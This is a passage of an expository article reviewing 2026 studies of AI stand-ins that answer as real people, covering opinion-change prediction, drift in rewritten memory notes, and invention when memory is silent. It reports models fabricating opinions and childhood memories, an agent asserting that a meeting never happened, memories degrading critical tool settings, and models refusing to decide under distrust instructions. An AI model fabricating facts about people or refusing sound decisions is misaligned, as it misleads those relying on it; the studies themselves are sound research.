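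According to Li and colleagues, the models mostly erred by predicting no change. GPT-4o's 88.9% on direction covers only cases where the person's opinion changed and the model had predicted a change, and a model that predicts change only in the obvious cases will nearly always get the direction right. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right about whether healthcare ratings would move only 38% of the time, but scored 100% on direction. Llama 3.3 70B detected more of the changes, with 68%, and its published scores imply about 80% on direction. The direction scores also rest on few cases. Judging from the decimals, GPT-4o got either eight out of nine or sixteen out of eighteen right.

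The measure of whether a model detects a change is also strict because it counts any movement, even from 6 to 7. Some small movements are probably chance variation, which no model could predict. The 80% retest figure allows for this but is uncertain, with an interval from 62% to 98%.

Stand-ins can also change their opinions too easily. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, built stand-ins for 341 people from their demographics and personality scores. The people had rated how much they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other participants' ratings, and had a chance to revise their own. When shown the same ratings, the stand-ins changed their answers more than the people had. For 11 of the 12 models, the changes also followed other people's opinions more closely. The correlation between how far others' views were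 from a participant's own and how much the participant changed was about 0.32 for people and around 0.5 for several of the models. A stand-in's change was only weakly related to its source person's, so it was also hard to predict who would change.

The two studies may disagree because they gave their models different information. A long interview in the prompt gives the model a stated position to stay consistent with, while a model given only a sketch of the person and other people's ratings has little to keep it from following those ratings. Neither kind of model seems to capture how firmly a particular person holds a view.

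### Longer interviews and retrieved excerpts

Giving the models more of the interview helped with present views but not with updated ones. Qwen2.5-32B's score on present views rose from 68.8% with only the first five questions and answers to 77.2% with the full interview, while its score on updated views fell from 61.8% to 59.0%. GPT-4o's score on updated views barely changed, from 64.2% to 63.1%. In a further test that allowed for differences between participants, accuracy on updated views stayed within one point of the starting level, however much of the interview was included.

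The useful material seems to come early in an interview. In 23 people's interviews about cameras, the researchers kept the first seven exchanges and replaced the rest with questions and answers about the weather. Accuracy stayed about the same, and sometimes rose slightly. When they removed the first seven exchanges and kept the rest, accuracy fell sharply.

The interview questions are a likely explanation. The chatbot first asks how far the person supports the policy and why, so the person states their main position almost at once. Many of the later questions are repetitive or odd. In a sample transcript, the chatbot treats "negative effect" as a topic in its own right and asks whether small changes in it would alter support for denser housing. The participant, who has already brought up crime many times, replies that it's called a negative effect because it affects people badly.

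The chatbot tried to find out what would change people's minds by asking, for instance, whether small changes in safety would noticeably affect "Support for Upzoning" or whether it would take larger ones. But that wording is about support in general, and participants often described what other people would think. A question such as "How far would rents have to fall before you supported this?" might reveal more about the person's own threshold. The results are therefore mainly evidence against making this kind of interview longer.

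Li and colleagues also tested several ways of selecting or processing the record, all with Qwen2.5-32B.

| What the model received | Present views | Updated views |
|---|---|---|
| Full interview | 77.2% | 59.0% |
| Five excerpts, chosen by shared words | 75.5% | 51.9% |
| Five excerpts, chosen by similar meaning | 73.0% | 59.2% |
| Full interview and excerpts chosen by shared words | 77.6% | 60.0% |
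| Full interview and excerpts chosen by similar meaning | 75.9% | 62.3% |
| Full interview and three written reflections | 76.2% | 58.2% |

The score on updated views fell by seven points when the model received five excerpts, chosen by matching words, instead of the full interview. A question about keeping footage for two days may share no words with the remark that matters, such as a complaint about police misusing data. Searching by meaning recovered the whole loss on updated views. But it did worse on present views, and its combined score for noticing changes and getting their direction right was about five points below that of the full interview. Excerpts can evidently help the model estimate a rating fairly well while leaving out what it needs to tell whether the person's opinion has changed.

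The written reflections made no real difference. They imitate a well-known design for AI agents with memory, in which the model first draws general conclusions about the person and then consults them when answering. The model predicted updated views best when it had the full interview and pointers to the relevant passages. If an interview fits in the prompt, there is little reason to show the model only parts of it.

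### Months after the interview

The questions in this study included what had changed, which gave the models information that a stand-in in actual use often lacks. If a rent rise or illness changed a person's opinion and the stand-in's memory contains nothing about it, the stand-in will most likely give the old answer.

Giving the model the news may not be enough for it to predict how a person's opinion will change. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used data from a survey that questioned people repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. They told some stand-ins the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events. The models usually recognised this information, but it hardly affected how accurately they predicted people's answers. Gemma-4-31B-it's accuracy stayed between 78.4% and 78.8% whichever information the researchers added.

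An average accuracy score can make this problem look smaller than it is. Suppose a stand-in is right about 70% of someone's yes/no opinions. A year later, 10% of those opinions have reversed, regardless of whether the stand-in had them right:

accuracy after a year = (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.66

Overall accuracy has fallen by four points, but the stand-in is now right only 30% of the time on the opinions that reversed. Someone who consults it because circumstances have changed is likely to ask about those opinions.

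Asking a stand-in the same question again won't reveal whether the person it is based on has changed their mind. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched to the other side of the scale 8.1% of the time. Several kinds of simulated respondent, run on a Qwen model, switched 15–18% of the time between two independent answers, although nothing about them had changed. These respondents were invented rather than based on real people, but a stand-in whose answers vary in the same random way could seem to change its mind for no reason.

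Nobody appears to have measured how fast a stand-in's accuracy declines. Measuring it would require interviewing people once, questioning them again after several months or years, and scoring the same stand-ins each time. The nearest evidence from interviews covers two weeks, over which the Stanford stand-ins' accuracy fell by 0.9 points. That figure can't simply be scaled up to a year, because much of a two-week difference is chance variation in people's answers, which doesn't accumulate as real changes of opinion do.

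*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions over a longer gap, using a panel study that has followed the same Americans since 1986. Language models predicted people's answers in 2019 from their answers up to 2011, and the best of 35 models was right 65% of the time. The researchers estimate that gaining another five percentage points would take over a thousand times more computing power if models improved only by getting larger. They tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so current systems could do better. The panel covers health, work and money as well as attitudes, and the 65% would be easier to interpret alongside the score for simply repeating each person's previous answer.

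A study of stand-ins needs that comparison too, because the person's own earlier answers to the test questions would show how much they had changed, and therefore how much of the stand-in's decline a new interview might undo. Until somebody runs such a study, there is no evidence for setting a time limit on the use of an interview. It is safer to ask the person again about any opinion that matters, especially after an event that might have changed it.

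## What happens to a stored record when an agent rewrites it

Rewriting a stored record can make it less accurate even if the person hasn't changed. The Stanford stand-ins avoided this problem because their software put the interview into the prompt word for word. An assistant that talks with someone for months accumulates too much text for that, so a language model usually condenses the conversations into notes and revises the notes later. In several 2026 experiments, condensing often removed words such as "for now" and "probably", which show how firmly someone holds a view. There is less evidence on the effects of repeated rewriting, and the findings conflict.

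### Four ways to keep a record

Putting the whole transcript in the prompt keeps the record complete. But it costs more as the record grows, and models recall material from the middle of a long prompt less reliably than material from either end, as Du (2026) points out in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*.

A rolling summary takes less space than a full transcript. Every so often, a model uses the old summary and the latest conversation to write a replacement. Once a detail drops out, it can't come back unless the person mentions it again. Condensing the interviews into lists of facts did little harm in the Stanford study, but there the model condensed each interview only once, from the full transcript.

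In other systems, a model writes short notes after a conversation, such as "The user works in financial services", and the software later fetches the notes closest in meaning to the question. Mem0, a widely used memory package, works this way, and its model can also change or delete existing notes. A note can stay the same for years if no new information affects it, whereas each update to a rolling summary could alter or lose any part of it.

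A fourth design keeps the original words beside the notes. *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company MemVerge that stores every turn of a conversation and maintains a separate profile of the user's preferences. When a search matches one turn, the software also fetches the turn before it and the two after it, because a remark about "the restaurant recommendation" means little by itself. The profile can still drift from what the person said, but the software can retrieve the original words.

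Many of these designs build on *Generative Agents* (2023), an earlier project by several of the Stanford researchers, in which 25 simulated characters lived in a small town. The software logged each character's observations in a "memory stream" with a time and an importance score. It also wrote reflections, or general conclusions drawn from the observations. Du reports that without reflections the characters' behaviour became repetitive within 48 simulated hours.

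That project used fixed rules for storing and fetching memories. In MemGPT, also from 2023, the model controlled what moved between its prompt and outside storage. Newer systems such as Memory-R1 learn when to add, change or delete an entry through trial and error. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that giving models this control makes errors cumulative. A bad search of a fixed log spoils one answer, but a bad rewrite stays in the store and the next rewrite builds on it.

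### From "usually prefer the train" to "refuses to fly"

In this invented example, someone tells an interviewer, "I usually prefer the train, but I fly when it saves a day." Three rewrites could change the remark as follows.

1. A model extracts a note: "Prefers trains; flies only to save time." "Usually" has gone, and "only" is new.
2. The software merges this with a separate note that the person worries about the climate: "Avoids flying because of the climate." The person never connected the two.
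3. A model shortens the profile to save space: "Refuses to fly because of the climate."

Somebody then asks the stand-in about a tax on flights. It supports the tax and explains that it gave up flying to help the climate. The real person still flies, would have to pay the tax and might oppose it. Their remark about trains was weak evidence either way, but the final note makes support look almost certain.

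Each version is close to the one before, so a check that compares only neighbouring versions could pass all three. The error becomes obvious only in comparison with the original remark.

Small losses also add up. If a qualifier such as "usually" has a 0.9 probability of surviving each rewrite, then:

probability of surviving three rewrites = 0.9³ = 0.73

probability of surviving ten rewrites = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

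The remark has two qualifiers, "usually" and "when it saves a day", and the chance that both survive ten rewrites is 0.12. This assumes that every rewrite is equally risky, that the losses are independent and that nothing restores a lost qualifier. The result depends heavily on the assumed chance that a qualifier survives each rewrite. If that chance is 0.99, a single qualifier has about a 0.9 chance of surviving all ten.

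### What condensing removes the first time

The most careful evidence is about the first step, turning a conversation into a note. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of statements that differed only in verb form, such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". The first suggests that the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed the "am working" version to "works" and left the other as it was, and it never made the opposite change.

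Commercial and open-source memory systems also made temporary statements sound permanent. With a DeepSeek model writing the notes, Mem0 changed the verb in 49 of 128 "am working" statements so that they sounded permanent. When the statements contained "for now", Mem0 dropped the phrase from 71% of its notes, and it dropped "at the moment" from 81%. In most of these cases, the only indication of time left in the note was a date. With a Gemini model, Mem0 changed the verb in 15 of 128 statements, so how often this happens depends on the model as well as the memory system.

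These changes can affect what a later model does with the note. On a scale from 0 to 100, three models rated an eight-month-old fact 16 to 32 points less likely to still hold when the note used "is working" instead of "works". In a separate test, one model acted without checking with the user on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes. Other models showed a smaller difference or none, and one showed the reverse. A stand-in that reads "avoids flying" instead of "is avoiding flights for now" therefore has less indication that the note may be out of date, but it may still give the same answer.

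Rewriting can also remove hedges. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave memory systems ten casual remarks that a colleague, Alice, had been promoted to administrator. Mem0 and LangMem, another memory package, stored all ten as plain facts. A store that kept the original wording changed none. Kwon then had models decide whether to grant Alice's requests when her true access level was lower. Given the note "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. When the note included "probably", two Claude models granted none and the other three granted 24–40%. Kwon's scenarios are few and artificial, but hedging made a large difference in them.

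Notes can also combine true details into a false claim. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 notes that models had written from two collections of long conversations. About a fifth remained unsupported even after a search of the earlier conversation for evidence. In one case, Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy and had a supportive social network, but the note said she was actively building the academy with that network's support. This resembles the second step in the train example, where the software joins two separate remarks and invents the link between them.

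Even a note with no false statements can leave out what a later question needs. *Grounding Memory Summarization in Utility Intent* (Lei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary summaries with summaries by a model that was given the later question in advance. Answers based on the second kind scored nearly twice as high. The researchers also trained a model to imitate those summaries from the conversation alone, without seeing the question, and its notes led to better answers than notes from five other memory methods. A designer who knows that a stand-in will face questions about politics could therefore instruct the note-writing model to keep the person's reasons and exceptions on political subjects.

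### What repeated rewriting does

Liu and Zhao also followed notes through further rounds of rewriting. They measured the share of notes that changed the status of an event, for example by turning a plan into something that had already happened. This share rose from 15.8% at extraction to 78.1% by the fourth round with a Gemma model, and from 12.0% to 92.6% with a Qwen model. The set of notes and the settings also changed between rounds, so Liu and Zhao don't attribute the whole rise to rewriting.

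Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, ran a more controlled comparison. A model read a long document in pieces and had to remember twelve facts. It recalled 33% to 56% of them when it kept overwriting its memory with a new summary, and it recalled the fewest when it summarised most often. It recalled about 95% when it kept the original pieces and searched them instead. The model was tiny by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably write better summaries.

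Losses can be much slower. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) describes a system that stores memories as a network of linked notes and periodically reorganises them. In a test on nine long conversations, 20 rounds of reorganising reduced the retention of rare facts and the quality of answers by about 12–13%, or less than 1% per round. The share of invented content in newly written notes didn't grow, though it was already about a quarter at the start.

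The difference may come partly from what the researchers measured. A system can keep the fact that someone prefers trains but drop the word "usually", and a test of rare facts would probably miss this. The designs also differ, since a network of notes doesn't need to fit everything into one shrinking text.

A length limit can remove a preference from a record even when the agent has understood it correctly. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces a user's favourite skincare brand through a growing summary. In session 8, the brand appeared 40% of the way through the text. By session 30, new material had pushed it to 93%. The software cut the end of each summary to stay within a word limit, and the brand was gone by session 35. The only remaining mention of skincare concerned the user's niece. A stand-in searching that summary for views on skincare could easily give the niece's opinion as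 the user's.

Some well-known accounts of drift contain no measurements. Du illustrates "summarization drift" with a hypothetical instruction never to call a production database, which disappears after three summaries. Lam and colleagues propose a framework for preventing drift but don't test how often it occurs. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) measures a decline, but in notes on how to solve tasks such as puzzles. No study seems to have followed a real person's opinion through repeated rewrites and then compared the stand-in's answers with the person's. The loss of qualifiers is well demonstrated, but it is still only plausible that repeated rewrites could lead a stand-in from "usually prefer the train" to a false opinion about taxes.

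### MEMDRIFT: personal traits applied to unrelated tasks

An accurate note can also mislead if the model applies it too widely. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, built a test of this called MEMDRIFT. It mainly measures changes in the model's behaviour, not in the stored record.

The test has 105 invented scenarios, three for each combination of five traits and seven professional fields. The traits are impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk and self-reliance. The fields include healthcare, finance and law. In each scenario, an AI assistant operates software for the user and chooses its settings. For example, the assistant has information that the user skims novels, and it has to merge a large product catalogue. Skimming novels is no reason to choose a "quick" check of the data over a "comprehensive" one.

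Every model did each task five times with no memories, five times with neutral memories and five times with memories that showed the trait. The researchers then calculated:

degradation rate = critical settings that changed for the worse / all critical settings

Each comparison is with the settings the model chose without memories. Across the eight models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with memories that showed a trait. Neutral memories did little harm, so most of the change came from the trait.

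Shared wording explains part of the effect. Some memories used the same words as the software's settings, so Dabas and colleagues replaced them with memories that showed the same trait in other scenarios and shared no words with the settings. With these memories, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. In an open model whose internal activity the researchers could inspect, the memories shifted that activity in the same direction as a direct instruction to have a trait such as impatience. When the researchers shifted it back, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

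The effect persisted when Mem0 and two other memory systems stored the preferences from simulated conversations. These systems often dropped the personal context of a remark and kept a general rule. A comment about always buying the cheapest groceries might become "prefers the cheapest option", which no longer mentions groceries, so the model is more likely to misapply it.

MEMDRIFT measures how badly things can go, not how often the problem occurs in practice, because another AI revised each scenario up to four times to make the effect as large as possible. It also covers only single actions with one piece of software. But the researchers found that 608 of 6,062 real software tools had settings that looked vulnerable. They tried to produce the effect in 50 of these and succeeded in 42, compared with 3 of 50 tools that had looked safe.

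MEMDRIFT doesn't test opinions or stand-ins, and its results are hard to apply to them. An assistant choosing data checks for a hospital should ignore its user's impatience, but a stand-in is supposed to carry traits over to new questions, because a thrifty person may want the government to spend less. Still, many people who shop for bargains support generous public services. MEMDRIFT gives reason to suspect that a model will overrate such links, and only the interviewed person's own answers can show whether it has.

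### When a new preference should replace an old one

People sometimes change their preferences openly in conversation and sometimes only imply the change. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested open changes. In each simulated conversation, a user stated a preference and later changed it, and the model then had to answer a question using the current preference.

| How the model got its memories | Correct, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Used the old preference, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Correct, Qwen3-8B | Used the old preference, Qwen3-8B |
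|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation in the prompt | 78% | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Simple search | 78% | 22% | 30% | 59% |
| MemGPT | 75% | 23% | 41% | 54% |
| A-Mem | 73% | 24% | 24% | 65% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
| LightMem | 51% | 49% | 24% | 70% |

With the stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, keeping the full conversation worked best at avoiding old preferences. With Mem0 and LightMem, the model used old preferences more than twice as often. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, every method did badly, including keeping the full conversation.

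Xiang and colleagues checked what the searches had returned for Qwen3-8B. LightMem returned only the old preference in 71% of cases, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. A-Mem returned both preferences in 99% of cases, but the model answered correctly only 24% of the time. With Mem0, accuracy was 53% when the search returned only the new preference and 26% when it returned both. Storing the new preference is therefore not enough if the model can't identify which one is current.

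Implied changes are harder for models to handle. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 cases in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg, then asks for help planning the week's commute. The best system answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often answered as if a question's false premise were true, such as that the user still cycles every day.

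Opinions are less clear-cut than facts. If a person mentions a broken leg, the agent can infer that they won't be cycling for a while, but not whether they still support a new cycle lane. It may be best for the agent to mark the old opinion as uncertain and ask again.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested how well agents learn the way a user likes to receive help. Agents that searched stored notes did no better than an agent with no memory. Agents that kept their memory in files did better and captured more changes of preference, but they then applied preferences in situations those preferences didn't cover, much as in MEMDRIFT.

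### How well the remedies work

Keeping the original words is the best-supported approach. It preserved every hedge in Kwon's test, kept recall at about 95% in Colaco and Lahjouji's, and, with the stronger model, reduced the use of old preferences in Xiang and colleagues'. Panthi and colleagues found that storing the user's own wording beside a note also made a model treat temporary and permanent facts differently again. None of these tests involved a stand-in's opinions, but HugAgent's results are consistent with them, since models predicted updated views best when given the full interview plus pointers to relevant passages. MemMachine answered about 92% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a standard test of memory for long conversations. The company that makes MemMachine reported that figure, and the test measures recall, not drift.

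Even if a store keeps a person's exact words, such as "I usually prefer the train," the person may have since stopped taking trains, and a model can still read too much into the statement.

Dates help less than they might seem to. Mem0 often kept the date of a remark while deleting "for now", and a date shows when someone spoke, not how long they expected the situation to last. Some systems go further and give older memories less weight. Lam and colleagues describe one formula:

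weight = exp(−(time since last use / scale)^shape)

With a scale of 180 days and a shape of 1, a memory's weight falls to 0.61 after 90 days without use and 0.13 after a year. But the count of days restarts whenever the system uses the memory, so an outdated opinion that people keep asking about would never fade. One scale also can't suit both a lifelong religious belief and a passing view of a politician.

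Marking an old preference as withdrawn seems better than deleting it. In a worked example from *HabitusMem* (2026), the marked record let an agent recognise the rejected preference in three wordings and avoid it each time. *EvoMemState* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a link between a musician's old and new choice of sounds leads the agent to the new one. Both are individual cases chosen to show the systems working, so they don't establish how much marking helps on average. A stand-in also has reason to keep old views because someone may ask what the person used to think.

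General warnings work poorly. In Kwon's test, labelling the false note about Alice "unverified" reduced wrongly granted requests from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped the errors, but the models then refused to decide even when the memory was correct. Giving them a second, reliable source fixed both problems. In MEMDRIFT, telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its 0.07 with neutral memories. In Xiang and colleagues' test, asking "Are you sure?" made models worse at choosing the current preference.

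Limiting the number of rewrites should reduce drift. *Remember Before You're Asked* reports almost no loss after three rounds, which is consistent with this. But a limit can't prevent damage in the first write. Instructions to preserve tense aren't dependable either. They eliminated the problem for two of the models that Panthi and colleagues tested and made it worse for two others.

Automatic checks before storage also often fail to catch unsupported notes. The models that Liu and Zhao used as checkers accepted 59–89% of them. Asking for more detailed checks can make a model reject valid notes. When a Gemma model had to confirm four extra details, all of them true, the share of valid notes it accepted fell from 93% to 3%.

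That leaves the source person as a possible checker. A person can correct only what the software shows them, and the correction has to change what the system later uses. According to *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), for instance, Mem0's delete operation responds to contradictions in new information and isn't a command for users. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) provides 135 requests to forget stored facts, which can be used to test user control. A system passes only if it later treats the fact as unavailable and doesn't reveal it.

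No one has yet properly measured how much user review improves a record. Users would probably catch "refuses to fly" more easily than "prefers trains", which most people would accept as close enough. Showing the source of each note should help, but reviewers need to see the whole exchange beside the note, not just the sentence the software cites, especially if other people will rely on the stand-in's answers about that subject. Liu and Zhao found that citations alone failed to support 43% of notes in one collection and 51% in the other, and that earlier parts of the conversation supported about 60% of those unsupported notes.

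## What a stand-in says when its memory is silent

When a stand-in's memory contains nothing about the subject of a question, the model can decline to answer, guess from what similar people think, or invent something. Suppose a retired nurse gives a long interview without mentioning zoos, and somebody asks her stand-in whether zoos should close. The model could reply that the interview didn't cover this. It could guess that a woman of her age and politics would want zoos kept open but run better. Or it could answer, "I've been against them since I saw a polar bear pacing its cage when I was six," inventing both an opinion and a childhood memory.

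Stand-ins often have to guess, since even a two-hour interview gave Park and colleagues' model no clear basis for most survey answers. The accuracy of a guess depends on the question. Giving everyone the most common answer was right 59% of the time on the Stanford survey, where each question has a short list of options. But when *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested four models with no memory of the user on 1,000 questions about individual users' preferences, every model passed fewer than 3%. Guesses based on a person's group are least accurate for people whose tastes don't fit that group, and GPT-4o-mini passed only 1.2% of the questions about preferences that ran against stereotype.

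Such a guess may also be the same for everybody. Park and colleagues ran their model for 200 participants without giving it any information about them. On the average question, 98% of the runs gave the same answer.

### Why answering in the first person favours guessing

Many prompts don't allow the stand-in to decline to answer. The survey prompt in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) requires exactly one answer per question and, when the answer is uncertain, the one that best fits the available evidence. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), models play an AI assistant's users. If the assistant asks something their instructions don't answer, they must respond as the character plausibly would and never say they are an AI.

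Even without such rules, speaking in the first person makes it harder for a stand-in to say that its memory has a gap. If the nurse's stand-in says "I don't know what I think about zoos", it makes a claim about the nurse that is probably false. The accurate reply is that the interview didn't cover zoos, but the nurse herself would never say that, so the model has to step out of the role to give it. Language models have also learned from a great deal of writing in which narrators know their own lives, which probably makes them unlikely to produce a narrator who doesn't.

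*Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the model had no person to represent. When users shared an experience and invited the model to respond in kind, it invented a past for itself on about 40% of turns. In one example, a model claims to have volunteered on a crisis line for young people. An instruction could remove the behaviour.

Designers can also reward stand-ins for not inventing an answer. *ARGUS* (2026) audits simulated customers, which pass if they say "I don't know" and fail if they make up an order number.

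### Invented events and invented opinions

An invented event usually includes something to check, such as a place, a date or another person. The nurse's family might know that she never visited a zoo as a child. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models on facts about its author's life. Leading models used as checkers scored 0.93 out of 1 at spotting inventions he had already identified, on a measure that combines the share of inventions they caught with the share of their flags that were correct.

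An invented opinion is usually hard to detect. If a nurse's interview never covered zoos, possibly nobody else has heard her talk about them either, and whichever view her stand-in expresses will sound plausible because many real people hold it. The model can also attach facts about her to the invented opinion, for example by saying that years of nursing made her hate to see any creature confined. This explanation can be mistaken for evidence because it fits her biography.

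An invented opinion can also be right by luck, which an invented childhood scene almost never is. If six in ten people want zoos to stay open, stand-ins that give that opinion without evidence will be right six times in ten, and a few successful checks could convince a user that their answers reflect people's actual views. Asking the nurse herself may not show whether her stand-in was right, because she may never have thought about zoos and might answer differently next month.

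Some facts are as hard to check as opinions. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for people who need help remembering, points out that there is no outside source for what somebody said in the user's kitchen. The user's memory can't serve as a check either, because the assistant is there to make up for its gaps.

### An autobiography of 366 days

In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined a book of 366 daily entries that AI had written about her life in the first person. Each entry was about 540 words and built around one anecdote. In July 2026, AI agents compared every anecdote with two memoirs, a 353,000-word collection of her writing and talks, and other records. They confirmed 12 anecdotes and found that the records contradicted 19. Most of the other entries placed real people, employers or settings in scenes that nothing in the records supported.

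The models that wrote the book in 2025 never received those records. They worked from a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. Some biographical details may have come from earlier messages in the chats or from the models' training, but Renze can't tell which. The audit shows what a model does when it has almost no information about a person but must still write a personal memory for every day. Its 96.7% failure rate doesn't measure how often stand-ins make errors when they have an interview to work from.

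The false entries often extended something true. Renze had lived in a recreational vehicle at Disney World, and one entry described a trip there "with the kids", although she has no children. She had lived on a sailboat in Mexico, and other entries described her preparing to sail to New Zealand or crossing oceans. The children, the ocean sailing and a car accident in adulthood each recurred across several months. The confirmed anecdotes were mostly facts about her career or stories she had often told in public, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee.

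Only the 19 contradicted entries, 5.2% of the book, are demonstrably wrong. Other anecdotes that fail the check may still be true, because people don't write down most of what happens to them.

To see whether records would help, Renze had newer models write new entries for 60 of the days. The table also includes a fresh rating of the original entries for those days. The AI raters in this test didn't know which model had written each entry.

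| Entries | Days | Confirmed | Real setting, unsupported scene | No link to the records | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original book, first audit | 366 | 12 | 227 | 108 | 19 |
| Original book, blind rating | 60 | 1 | 16 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, no records | 60 | 0 | 1 | 59 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no records | 60 | 0 | 14 | 46 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, with excerpts from the records | 60 | 10 | 26 | 24 | 0 |

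When given excerpts from the records, GPT-5.4 produced ten entries that the rater could confirm. The other 83.3% still failed (95% interval 72–91%), even though the prompt had told the model to use only supported material and to say when it didn't know.

However, the model had only limited access to the records. For each day, the software took up to six words from the quotation and fetched the six three-line passages that contained the most of them. A quotation about courage would bring up passages containing the word "courage", whether or not they described a real event. The template still called for an anecdote. The raters also saw only excerpts, so they may have failed some true stories because the search had missed the source. A model with a full transcript and permission to skip a day would probably do better.

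The study covers one person, who is also its author. AI made nearly all the judgements, and Renze ruled on only four points. Two further AI raters each checked 60 days of the original book and agreed with the first audit on 95% and 98% of days about whether the anecdote was confirmed. Such high agreement is easy to reach when almost no anecdotes are confirmed, and the raters upheld only one of the four "confirmed" verdicts in their samples. On the four finer categories, their agreement was 0.39 and 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of entries with a real setting and an unsupported scene was 62% in the first audit and ranged from 27% to 82% in the later ratings. The finding that almost no anecdotes were confirmed is therefore much better established than the claim that most of the inventions had real settings.

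### The unopened folder

A model can also invent things when the answer is in the records but its search misses it. In *Be careful, Karen*, Sadki describes spending an evening building an agent that answered as Karen Watkins, a foundation's board president and Sadki's long-time mentor. Sadki built it from calls, board minutes and messages instead of an interview, and it searched the foundation's files before each answer.

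The agent made four false statements in its first answer. It said that one role had an authority it doesn't have, said that a meeting hadn't taken place, misread an arrangement, and said that a figure couldn't be found. It also opened by regretting six months of silence between Watkins and Sadki, who had spoken nine hours earlier. The agent had searched Sadki's working notes, a task tracker and some strategy documents, but it had never opened the folder of meeting records, which held the information it needed.

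The agent found no record of a meeting and stated that no meeting had happened. It could accurately have said only that it had found no record. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) includes a way to test for this kind of error. For each of 50 invented people, the test has questions about six events in their past and six plausible ones that never happened. A system that answers "no" whenever a search finds nothing would do well on the events that never happened and badly on real ones that the search had missed.

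The agent can still make mistakes after opening the right folder. It also apologised for not signing a document that Watkins had signed four weeks before, which Sadki traced to an incorrect row in a list of commitments. Later, Sadki asked how to build better relationships with partners, and the agent replied, "You lead with the gift. You never name the price." It had inferred this from a tracker of signed agreements, which was accurate but showed only the outcome of each relationship, not the reasons behind it. The agent guessed at people's intentions and, according to Sadki, misread every relationship.

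This is one builder's account of one agent, and only Sadki judged which statements were false. Someone with the files could check the claims about the meeting and the signature, but Sadki had to know the partners to reject the criticism.

### Unsupported claims about a user

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often models make things up about people they know little about. They wrote or collected profiles of 150 invented people and gave 12 models three facts about each, usually an occupation and a hobby or two. The models did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the person or describing their apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the models' 143,616 claims into four categories.

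| Category | What it covers | Average share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates one of the three facts | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step beyond the facts | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Relies on what people in such a group are like | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues found that 35% to 49% of claims, depending on the model, were unsupported, meaning they were stereotypes or fabrications. A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 95% of them about whether the claim was supported. These figures measure how often models go beyond their evidence. Some of the unsupported claims may still be correct, because a claim counts as unsupported even if it happens to match the rest of the invented person's profile.

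The share of unsupported claims varied widely by task. It was 27% when the models chose a gift, because they could start from a hobby the person had mentioned. It rose to 48% for a letter of recommendation, which has to praise specific achievements, and 58% for a description of the apartment. A stand-in faces a similar range of tasks. It can work from the nurse's hobbies when asked what present she would like, but to describe her happiest holiday it needs details that the interview may not contain.

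Three facts are far less than a long interview provides, and the models were writing about a user rather than answering as one. A fuller record should leave fewer gaps, but it also gives models more to misread, as *RealCompanion* (2026) found when it built profiles from real people's conversations. Its checks rejected 2,654 of 7,176 proposed claims, or 37%. Of the rejected claims, 1,508 cited no evidence, 693 cited evidence that didn't support them, and 453 were unreliable for other reasons.

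A model can also store an unsupported guess in the memory, where it can later be mistaken for evidence. In a small pilot with two invented people, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. The number of traits that GPT-5.5 had inferred and stored rose from about 19 to 125, although the prompt told models to keep earlier entries, which inflates the totals. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after one of the people described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

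### Can a stand-in's confidence reveal a guess?

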